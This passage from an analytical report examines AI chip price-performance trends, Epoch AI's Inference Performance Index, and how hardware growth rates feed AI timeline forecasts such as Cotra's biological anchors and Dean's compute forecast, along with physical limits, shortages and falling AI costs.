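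The advertised bandwidth is also available only over short distances. In Nvidia's DGX H100 server, eight GPUs can communicate at the full 900 gigabytes per second. Larger clusters rely on ordinary network technologies such as Ethernet and InfiniBand, whose traffic reaches the network hardware through PCIe.

*Heterogeneous Computing* ranks interconnect as the next bottleneck in running models after memory bandwidth and capacity, because the intermediate results that chips exchange rarely exceed what NVLink can carry.

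The term "one GPU" has become ambiguous because a GPU can now contain several dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Chip-printing machines can expose at most 858 square millimeters of silicon at once, which limits the size of a single die, so manufacturers join several. AMD's MI250X and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs each have two. A second die can double the speed per GPU without any improvement in the dies themselves. Speed per dollar is less misleading because the buyer pays for both dies.

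### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by how well they run trained models (inference). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explained that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s does.

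The index models the same agentic workload on every chip, according to a summary in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). In agentic work, an AI system carries out a task in many steps, and the caches become large because the text it has to keep track of keeps growing. The index expresses each chip's capacity in GB300 equivalents, with an H100 at about 0.04. One GB300 can therefore do the agentic work of roughly 25 H100s, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of one H100.

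Memory capacity probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves 140 for users' caches. Eight B300s (the GB300's GPU) have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves 1,804, nearly 13 times as much. This example ignores bandwidth and arithmetic speed, and the ratio depends heavily on the size of the model. With 400 gigabytes of weights, it falls to about eight.

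A chip's capacity also depends on how many other chips it is connected to. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives a GB300 in a group of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight. A group of 72 can work with one copy of the weights instead of the nine that nine groups of eight would need. Each chip then has more memory for caches and spends less of its bandwidth reading weights, but it has to exchange more data with the others. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra Pushes Agentic AI Performance to New Heights* gives the total bandwidth of the 72-GPU network as 130 terabytes per second. That works out to 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, twice that of the H100.

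These capacities are per chip, and Epoch AI's price figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. A dollar spent on GB300s would therefore buy around 16 times as much agentic inference as a dollar spent on H100s, but only 2.3 times as much total processing performance. The factor of 16 overstates the GB300's advantage because the prices exclude the servers and the network that joins the 72 chips.

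A separate benchmark, AA-AgentPerf from Artificial Analysis, also supports a large gain. It measures how many active agents a system can support. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* a 20-fold advantage for the GB300 over Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The two factors need not match exactly, since the tests use different workloads and compare different chips.

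The index still depends on the workload that Epoch AI chose, and such choices have to be specific. For an earlier model, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI assumed that companies were serving the open model Kimi K2.6 on groups of 72 chips, and that a general request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Shorter inputs need smaller caches, which would probably reduce the GB300's lead.

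A system's total output also depends on how fast it must serve each user. Nexithon Technologies cites results from the benchmarking group MLCommons for a system built on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. With five simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, the total rose 61-fold to about 49,000 tokens per second, but each user got only 32.

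Software and system design can change a chip's capacity without changing the chip. WEKA, which sells storage and so has an interest in the result, and Nebius, a cloud company, tested a server with eight B300s. It produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour after they added shared storage for users' caches. Without that storage, 60 percent of the server's input processing was of text it had already processed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives another example, Nvidia's practice of assigning the arithmetic-heavy and memory-heavy phases of inference to different GPUs. This raises utilization considerably without changing any specification on the data sheet.

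## How the trends feed compute and timeline forecasts

Many forecasters of advanced AI first estimate how much computation training such a system would take, then predict when someone could afford it. For the second step, they need to estimate how fast computation per dollar will grow.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called "biological anchors", set the pattern. She wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the training computation from several comparisons with biology, such as how much computation a human brain performs, and weighted them by plausibility. She then looked for the year in which

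largest training budget × computation per dollar ≥ computation required

Budgets grow over time, chips deliver more per dollar, and better algorithms reduce the computation required.

Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double about every 2.5 years. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes from her draft, she places this rate between Moore's law, which she describes as a doubling every one to two years, and the doubling every three to four years she had found for 2008 to 2018. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, she also expected computation per dollar to level off at about a million times its 2020 level. That would take 20 doublings, or 50 years at her rate. An early response, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, called her forecast too optimistic and predicted that hardware progress would slow.

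Hobbhahn and Besiroglu later found a price-performance doubling time of 2.46 years, almost exactly what Cotra had assumed. Cotra has since moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier. It originally centered on the 2050s, but her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 35 percent chance by 2036 and 50 percent by 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox used Epoch AI's data and got 10.7-fold. Both forecasters came close on spending and computation per dollar, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure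 was about 200 percent. This difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

So a forecaster can get the hardware rate right and still miss by a decade or more. Astral Codex Ten quotes a related criticism by Hobbhahn of Cotra's model. Cotra used single fixed values for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic efficiency, which don't show how much the forecast depends on them. Hobbhahn wanted distributions that change over time.

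### The hardware input in later forecasts

Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's by including the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) from 2053 to 2043. His growth rate for computation per dollar was close to hers, so it contributed little to the change. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the median date moved to 2030.

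A 2023 Epoch AI study estimated the cost of past training runs from the known amount of computation they used. One of its two methods used Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's trend in GPU price-performance. In this calculation, faster improvement in price-performance implies slower growth in spending, because the amount of computation is already known and cheaper computing accounts for more of its growth.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, took another route for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He projected how much computing power factories could make:

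1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.25 times as much computing power each year

The factor of 1.35 a year is Epoch AI's historical trend. It matches the 2023 study's figure for growth in FP32 speed per chip, not price-performance, and Dean applies it to speed per unit of silicon area. To check it, he compares the H100, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in FP16, with his projection for Nvidia's Rubin chip, at 6 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Rubin would have about 2.4 times the silicon, so speed per unit of area would grow 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

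The 1.65 figure is based on bottlenecks in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. Dean expected raw capacity in each to double every year, then lowered the estimate because the newer products are harder to make.

Dean projects that the total cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power will fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. Computing power per dollar would then grow 35 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years, which is close to Cotra's assumption. But his cost figure covers more than the chip. Prices are also only an output of his model, so a mistake in the cost figure would not change his forecast of how many chips exist.

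### How much the doubling time matters

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 times as much computation as it can buy today. That is about ten doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 = 9.97), and the wait is

years = 9.97 ÷ (1/*T* + *s*)

where *T* is the doubling time of price-performance in years and *s* is the number of times spending doubles each year. The table compares the 2022 study's doubling time with the one from the 2026 study of chip sales.

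| Growth in spending | Wait if *T* = 2.46 years | Wait if *T* = 1.7 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 years | 16.9 years | 7.6 years |
| 3% a year | 22.2 years | 15.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 2× a year | 7.1 years | 6.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 3.5× a year | 4.5 years | 4.2 years | 0.3 years |

The choice of price-performance doubling time moves the forecast date by more than seven years if the budget is flat, but by only about four months if the budget grows 3.5-fold a year, the recent pace for frontier training costs. Four months is much less than the uncertainty in any other part of a timeline forecast.

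The hardware doubling time still affects the final budget. If spending doubles every year, a budget that starts at $100 million grows 136-fold to $13.6 billion at the slower rate of hardware improvement, and 78-fold to $7.8 billion at the faster one. A company might be able to raise the smaller sum but not the larger.

The sooner spending slows, the more the upper rows of the table matter. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one reason to expect a slowdown, which is that projects take about a year longer to build for every tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to about 2035. Epoch AI notes that the slowdown applies mainly to a company's total computing power, so a single training run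 could keep growing faster for a while by taking a larger share.

### Spending and hardware in recent growth

The sales data behind the 1.7-year figure also show how much of the industry's recent growth came from better chips. The numbers below, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly table, compare each fourth quarter with the one a year earlier.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
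|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.56× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

In the first year, most of the growth came from higher spending. In the second, as buyers moved to Blackwell, better hardware accounted for slightly more than half. The first row somewhat overstates spending growth because the data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024.

If the second row used the GB300's 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed, the gain in performance per dollar would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5, roughly equal to the growth in spending. At either speed, hardware contributed far more than it usually does to frontier training. Epoch AI reports that training computation has grown 5-fold per year since 2020, and spending accounts for almost four-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

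The compute used in frontier training can grow faster than the supply of chips for a time if the leading companies take a larger share of the total or train for longer. Dean assumes that the leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year, which raises the growth of its computing power from 2.25-fold to about 3.4-fold a year. Recent spending is consistent with a growing share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI, compared with 1.56-fold for all chip purchases in 2025. But a share cannot exceed 100 percent, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that the industry as a whole would have to build faster for scaling to continue, even though its capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

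Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for the supply side, and they are easy to mix up:

- Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.
- New capacity, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.
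- Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's listing.

The figures for total and new capacity differ mainly because they cover different years. Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales as well, so it includes the surge of 2023. For a forecast that starts now, 2.5-fold a year is the better guess. Five years of growth gives a factor of nearly 400 at the higher rate and about 100 at the lower one. Dean expected annual production to rise about 2.2-fold a year from 2024 to 2026, which was slightly too cautious judged by the lower rate.

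The 4.6-fold figure comes from the Inference Performance Index, so it suits forecasts of how many AI agents companies can run. Forecasts of training runs should still use the ordinary computing figures.

### Physical limits

All of these forecasts extend a trend, but chips can't keep improving by the same means forever. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu examined this in *Predicting GPU Performance*, published by Epoch AI in December 2022, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of cores (the units that do the arithmetic) and the process size (a rough measure of transistor size) together explained 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of FP32 speed. Doubling the number of cores was associated with about 89 percent more speed, and halving the process size with about 32 percent more.

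They then projected transistor size and the number of cores forward until each hit a limit. They assumed transistors could not shrink below 0.7 nanometers, less than the width of two silicon atoms, and allowed for progress stopping at a somewhat larger size. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, down to a minimum that they based on past GPUs. Across 1,000 simulations, the median date was 2030 for the transistor limit and 2033 for the core limit. They concluded that speed would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per GPU in FP32, excluding tensor cores.

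They seem to have made an error in converting this ceiling into cost. They give 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per dollar over three years, but that is the total for one GPU. At $10,000 per GPU, the ceiling would be 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per dollar.

The prediction that physical limits will cause a plateau remains untested, although FP32 performance already appears to have levelled off. The Blackwell Ultra of 2025 reaches 80 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, just under the predicted range and only about a fifth more than the H100 of 2022. If performance had kept doubling every 2.69 years, the earlier pace for top GPUs, it would have reached about 145 trillion. Physical limits didn't cause this shortfall. Nvidia made both chips with closely related TSMC processes, and Blackwell's second die left room for much more FP32 arithmetic, but Nvidia used the space for other things.

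There are other reasons not to treat 2033 as the end of progress. The model ignores chips with stacked layers of circuits and relies on process size, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu themselves call a made-up term. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting GPU performance* suggested using transistors per unit of area instead, which can be measured. In the same discussion, one of the study's authors said they had done the work partly to test Cotra's 2.5-year estimate, and that he now thought her rate too optimistic in the long run. He expected progress to slow "a bit" over the next decade, but not to stop.

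A slowdown matters more the later one expects advanced AI to arrive. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years from 2020 and then stopped in 2033, hardware would have contributed a factor of about 37, far less than the factor of a million that Cotra allowed for. Much of the probability she placed on the second half of the century would then depend on another source of growth. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a broader version of this objection, that her model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI now seems on track to reach general intelligence before Moore's law breaks down. That is a good answer only if one expects general intelligence within a few years, rather than in 2060.

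### Shortages

Even if chips keep improving, buyers may not be able to get them at the trend price. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell chips, running the large open model Kimi K2.6, could generate about 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are more typical of long coding sessions, the estimate was only 500 million. Epoch expected this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about 10-fold a year. If both rates continued, demand relative to capacity would roughly triple every year.

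The level of demand is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI applied the heavy AI use reported at Meta and Apple to every software engineer who uses AI daily, which gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Blackwell chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but might not if they were long. The growth comparison is also imprecise, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of these tokens come from small, cheap models. If models are shrinking, a tenfold rise in tokens needs much less than a tenfold rise in chips. The 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity would also narrow the gap, but not close it.

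In a shortage, chip price-performance could stop being a good guide to how much compute a developer can buy, because sellers can raise prices or ration. Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours, which is some sign of rationing. There is less evidence of a shortage in chip prices. Epoch AI's price for the H100 fell between 2023 and 2025, during intense demand, but the series ends there and could easily miss a recent increase. A forecaster who expects shortages to last would do better to start from production, as Dean did, than from price.

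### The price of a given level of AI performance

Chips are only one reason why AI gets cheaper, and recently a minor one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

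If chips deliver 49 percent more per dollar each year, they account for a factor of about 1.5 out of the 13. The remaining factor of nearly 9 has to come from smaller models, better algorithms, more efficient software and lower profit margins. Margins may matter a good deal just after a new level of performance appears. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. One reader of their article argued that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

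*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a much lower estimate from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They found algorithmic progress of about 3-fold a year, which is still twice the contribution of hardware. None of these rates can simply replace the hardware input in a model like Cotra's, because they describe the cost of running a model at a level that AI has already reached, while she asked when someone could afford to train a new one.

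Some forecasters extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of using hardware prices. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that this horizon doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. Extending that trend to tasks that take a month or a year requires no estimate of FLOP per dollar or of how much computation a brain performs. But spending on computing power grew several-fold a year during the period the trend covers, and the horizon may grow more slowly if that spending growth slows.
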